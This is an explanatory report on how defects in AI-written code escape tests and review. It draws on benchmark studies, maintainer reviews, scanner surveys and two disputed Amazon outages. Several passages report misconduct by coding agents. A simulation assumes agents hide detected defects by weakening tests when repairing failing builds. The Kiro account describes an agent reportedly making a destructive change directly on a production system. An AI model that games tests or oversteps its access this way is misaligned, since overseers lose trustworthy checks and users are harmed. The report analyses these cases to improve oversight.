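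Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, tested whether agents foresee defects they haven't been told about. They collected 212 pairs of pull requests (PRs) from 35 popular open-source projects. The first PR in each pair introduced a defect, and the second fixed it a median of 88 days later. The researchers gave an agent the task from the first PR, with no hint about the defect, then ran two sets of tests on its solution, one for the original task and one for the defect.

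Across eleven models, agents completed the original task 60.7% of the time on average, but completed it without the defect only 14.8% of the time. So about three quarters of the solutions that passed the first set of tests failed the second. Some of those failures may be false alarms. OpenAI points out that developers write pull request tests to validate one particular change, so the tests may reject other correct solutions. When Patel and colleagues described the defect to five of the models, though, those models fixed it 91% of the time.

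The benchmark can't show that agents are more careless than people. It contains only defects that a developer introduced and that got past the project's checks, so the original developers would score zero. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 24.5%.

The experiments with self-review bear more directly on the formula. Three models inspected their own finished work and repaired whatever they found.

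| Model | Defect tests passed before self-review | After | Share of the gap closed | Original tasks completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.6% | 46.4% | 23% | 77.8% → 68.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.0% | 34.1% | 13% | 84.4% → 69.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 28.8% | 30.5% | 2% | 59.9% → 57.1% |

By this rough measure, a model that reviews its own work misses 77% to 98% of the defects it missed the first time. These defects are unusually hard to find, so the miss rate would probably be lower for ordinary mistakes. The figures still suggest that a team shouldn't count an agent's review of its own code as an independent check. The models also broke working solutions during review, as the last column shows.

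A different model might make a better reviewer, but it is unclear how much a second model from another company would help. Patel and colleagues describe one task that all eleven models failed. That failure is not evidence for or against shared blind spots, because success rates were low enough for it to happen by chance. If the models failed independently and the tasks were equally hard, all eleven would fail about 17% of the tasks, or 35 of the 212.

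### Agents that repair failing builds

Alenezi's simulation assumes that when an agent repairs a failing build, it hides 15% of the detected defects it handles instead of fixing them, for example by weakening the test. The agents also write extra tests, which catch some of the defects that the existing tests miss.

The following calculation uses Alenezi's values for a team whose agents handle three quarters of the repairs.

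| Of every 100 defects that reach the tests | Strong tests | Weak tests |
|---|---|---|
| Missed without agents | 15 | 45 |
| Missed with the agents' extra tests | 10.5 | 31.5 |
| Caught, then hidden by an agent | 10.1 | 7.7 |
| Total that get through with agents | 20.6 | 39.2 |

The agents help the team with weak tests and harm the team with strong ones, because strong tests catch more defects, which gives an agent more to hide. The simple version of the amplifier view predicts the opposite. The team with strong tests still lets fewer defects through, but the share it lets through rises by more than a third.

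The result depends heavily on the assumption that agents hide 15% of the defects they handle, which nobody has measured. With the other values unchanged, the team with strong tests would benefit from the agents if that share were below about 7%. A company could find out its own figure by checking how often agents fix a failing build by editing the test instead of the code.

### What tests leave for reviewers

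METR (2026) investigated how much work remains for reviewers after an AI agent's code has passed its tests. Four active maintainers of the open-source projects scikit-learn, Sphinx (a documentation tool) and pytest (a testing tool) reviewed 296 patches by AI agents. Nearly all the patches had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real issues in open-source projects. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

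The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treats this rate as a measure of how much maintainers' judgements vary, and divides the agents' acceptance rates by it. For example, if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score would be 50%.

After this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' patches that passed the tests. The models' scores were on average 24.2 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the tests, and 34.9 points lower without the adjustment.

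Half overestimates the share of patches that contained a defect. The maintainers could reject a patch because it failed to solve the problem, broke other code, or was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Only the first two problems would usually harm users. METR mainly studied Anthropic models, and in the later ones fewer patches failed the tests, while poor code quality accounted for a larger share of the failures.

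The agents also had only one attempt at each task, whereas a developer can revise a patch after a reviewer's comments, so METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The newest model tested was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025, so the result is weak evidence of how often maintainers would reject the work of current agents.

An earlier comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), used harder tasks. The human patches averaged more than 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the later study. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its patches by hand and found none they could merge without changes. The problems included missing tests, bad formatting and generally poor code, so most would have taken up maintainers' time without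 affecting users.

Both studies matter more if human review is shrinking, as it was at the company with the target of doubling output. A high rejection rate mainly wastes maintainers' time when they read every patch, but if nobody reads a patch, any faults the tests missed go into the shared code. Even attentive reviewers miss some faults. A developer quoted in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) described an "insidious" PR in which the AI had fixed the problem, but the team noticed what was wrong with the change only after merging it.

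### What scanners find in AI-written code

Scanning code that AI tools have already added to real projects can also show what gets through. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) scanned 302,579 commits from 6,299 GitHub projects, each explicitly marked as written with help from one of five AI tools. They scanned the code just before and after each commit, and counted an issue as new only if it was on a line that the commit had changed.

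| Type of issue | New issues | Share of issues | Commits with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells (code that is hard to maintain) | 432,748 | 89.3% | 8.5% |
| Correctness | 28,931 | 6.0% | 0.5% |
| Security | 22,687 | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| All | 484,366 | 100% | 9.1% |

More than 90% of the commits added no issue that the scanners could detect. In the rest, the scanners flagged 484,366 issues. Nearly nine in ten were code smells, such as unused variables, which rarely affect users. When the researchers checked a sample of 99 issues by hand, about 86% were real.

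The correctness issues are the most relevant to escaped defects, and about 82% of them were references to undefined variables or other undefined names. Only about one in 183 commits added correctness issues, but these commits added an average of 17.5 each, so a few commits with very many issues could account for much of the total.

AI-written commits also removed old issues. They fixed 439,817 code smells, slightly more than they added. But they added more correctness issues than they fixed, and about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed. Liu and colleagues suggest that code smells are easier for AI tools to clean up because they follow simple patterns, while fixing correctness and security issues requires understanding what the program does.

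Of the issues that the researchers could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project. The share was similar for issues more than nine months old (22.8%) and those less than three months old (21.3%). Developers seem to fix or overwrite most issues early and then leave the rest alone, rather than steadily work through the backlog, which we would expect to leave fewer of the old issues. However, the projects may also have changed over time.

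The 22.7% survival rate doesn't measure how many defects reach users. Most of the surviving issues are presumably code smells, though the study doesn't give separate survival rates for the three types. The researchers also searched every branch of each project, so some commits may never have been released.

Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, scanned 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents in Python projects, comparing the code before and after each merge. About 16% of the fixes (190) added at least one new issue, and 89% of the new issues were code smells, almost exactly the share that Liu and colleagues found. Larger PRs added more issues, which explained most of the differences between agents.

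The scanner classed only 48 of the 1,190 new issues as bugs, but it gave 41 of those its highest severity rating. Of the 48 bugs, 23 were calls that passed the wrong number of arguments to a function, and 16 of those calls came from Claude Code. Claude Code had only 15 PRs in the sample, so one bad PR could be responsible for most of them. A call like this crashes as soon as Python runs it, so either no test had run those lines or the scanner was wrong.

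Neither study compares the AI-written code with code written by people, which Cynthia and colleagues list as a limitation. Liu and colleagues deliberately left out a comparison because so much AI use leaves no trace that they did not trust any sample of "human" commits. So the studies show what kinds of problems AI-written code contains, but not whether people would have made fewer. The checked repairs in popular projects are better evidence on that question, and agent PRs needed them more often than human PRs did.

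Every issue in these two studies is also one that the project could have caught by running the same scanner before the merge.

### Why tests miss some faults

The examples below come from Patel and colleagues and from Liu and colleagues. People introduced the first two faults, and AI tools introduced the other four.

| Fault | Why tests can miss it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Pytest began to recognise virtual environments by a marker file that one popular kind of environment lacks | The tests pass on any machine where the file exists | 25 days |
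| A library read the output of a user's function twice, but some kinds of output can be read only once | A test that uses an ordinary list works both times | Until a one-line fix in a later PR |
| A function in Firecrawl, a tool for collecting web pages, used a variable that did not exist | Python reports this only when it runs the line | 42 days |
| ArchiveBox, a web-archiving tool, ignored every error when it loaded a data file | There is no error for a test to detect | A few hours |
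| A search tool waited for another website's reply with no time limit | The website replies promptly during the test | Still present when the researchers checked |
| A Microsoft data tool put a table name from the user directly into a database command | Tests use ordinary names, not names written by an attacker | Several weeks |

Running more of the code would have exposed the Firecrawl fault. The other faults are harder to catch, because a test could run every line and still pass. Somebody has to imagine an unusual environment, a slow website or a hostile user to write a test that fails. Anyone who had imagined it while writing the code would probably have handled it there.

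Silent defects, which give wrong results without raising an error, are especially hard to catch. In 129 of Patel and colleagues' 212 pairs, the defect was silent. Agents avoided 12.5% of these defects and 18.5% of those that raised an error. Asking the agents to consider edge cases before they started helped two of the three models tested. GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task without the defect 31.6% of the time, up from 18.4%, and Claude Opus 5 did so 32.6% of the time, up from 24.5%, but Claude Sonnet 5's rate fell.

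The shop could catch the double discount by testing a rule instead of a single example. The rule would be that the total discount on an order never exceeds the value of the discount code, and a computer would test it with thousands of random sequences of clicks, reloads and payments. This works only if somebody writes the right rule, ideally someone who hasn't seen the agent's code and so is less likely to repeat its misreading.

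### Two disputed incidents at Amazon

Amazon's public statements about two incidents show how hard it is to decide whether AI caused a failure, even when a company has all the records.

In December 2025, Cost Explorer, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their spending, failed in one of AWS's 39 geographic regions. The Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, had caused the failure. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who used them, and the engineers did not need a second person's approval to make changes.

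Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically a role with the wrong access permissions, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It also said the event was very limited and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. Afterwards it required peer review for access to production systems.

The two accounts are compatible, because an agent can make a destructive change when somebody has given it too much access, and the outage then depends on both. In its reply, Amazon calls the access the cause and neither confirms nor denies that Kiro made the change. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an incident database entry, focuses on the tool's actions and lists the disruption as lasting 13 hours. The entry's summary is AI-generated and does not represent the OECD's official view. The same outage would count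 as an AI failure in one set of statistics and as human error in another.

If the reports are right, the agent acted directly on a production system, with no pull request for anyone to test or review, so this was probably not an escaped defect in the usual sense. The formula covers only changes that go through the normal checks, so it leaves out this second source of failures at companies that give agents access to production.

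The other dispute concerns Amazon's online shop. Fortune (2026) reported four high-severity incidents in one week in March, including one that kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for about six hours. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes an internal briefing note, seen by the Financial Times, that described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to Fortune, that reference was later deleted.

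Amazon responded on 11 March, three weeks after its statement about Kiro (Quinn, 2026, *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*). It said that none of the recent incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied the Ars Technica headline's claim that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI.

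If Amazon was describing the same four incidents as Fortune, three of them had nothing to do with AI, and AI-written code caused none of them. Amazon has an interest in this conclusion because it sells AI coding tools, but it also has the records, and it says that the Financial Times corrected some of its initial claims. Amazon's reply covers only about a week of outages, but the deleted reference concerned a pattern that went back to the third quarter of 2025.

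Amazon also says that the cause of the one AI-related incident was "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let an engineer's mistake spread further than it should have. This is hard to accept in full, since the engineer was following the AI tool's advice. It is unclear whether the engineer would have made the same mistake without it. Someone who opens an old wiki page can see that it is old and might check with a colleague, but an AI tool's answer based on that page may look as current as any other. But people followed outdated instructions long before AI tools existed, and this engineer might have done so too.

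The incident would not appear in any study that looks for AI-written code, because the AI wrote no code. A technology leader answering a survey about outages caused by AI code might still count it.

### What an incident report should record

Most of the disagreement about Amazon comes from missing details, which an incident report could include at little cost.

| Record | What it helps to settle |
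|---|---|
| The exact change or action that caused the failure, and any older fault that it triggered | Whether new code was involved at all |
| Who or what wrote the change, with the tool, the model and any human edits | Whether the code was AI-written |
| Any AI advice that a person followed | Whether AI contributed without writing code |
| Which tests ran on the faulty lines, and who wrote them | Whether the tests shared the author's misreading |
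| Whether a person read the faulty lines before release | Whether review missed the fault or never took place |
| The permissions that the person or agent had | Whether tighter access would have prevented the failure |
| The dates of merge, release and discovery | Which tools and practices the team was using at the time |

The investigators should also write down whether they think the failure would have happened without AI, and explain why so that other people can check their judgement. In Amazon's case, it would help to know whether other engineers had made the same mistake using the same wiki page before the AI tool existed.

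An agent's records can supply some of these details. *Agent Trajectories as Evidence for Software Quality Assurance* proposes that teams keep a log of what an agent read, which tools it used, what it changed and how it checked its work. The log could show, for instance, that the agent never opened the file containing the discount rules, or that it read them and misunderstood. The faulty code might look the same in both cases, but the first problem calls for better access to information and the second for a clearer rule.

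Companies need the same records for failures that had nothing to do with AI, and a count of all the changes they release, because a high share of incidents traced to AI doesn't by itself show that AI-written changes are riskier. If AI wrote 90% of a company's changes and those changes caused 80% of its incidents, an AI-written change was less than half as likely to cause an incident as one written by a person (80/90 ÷ 20/10 = 0.44). The company would still have to check whether its developers had kept the riskiest work for themselves.
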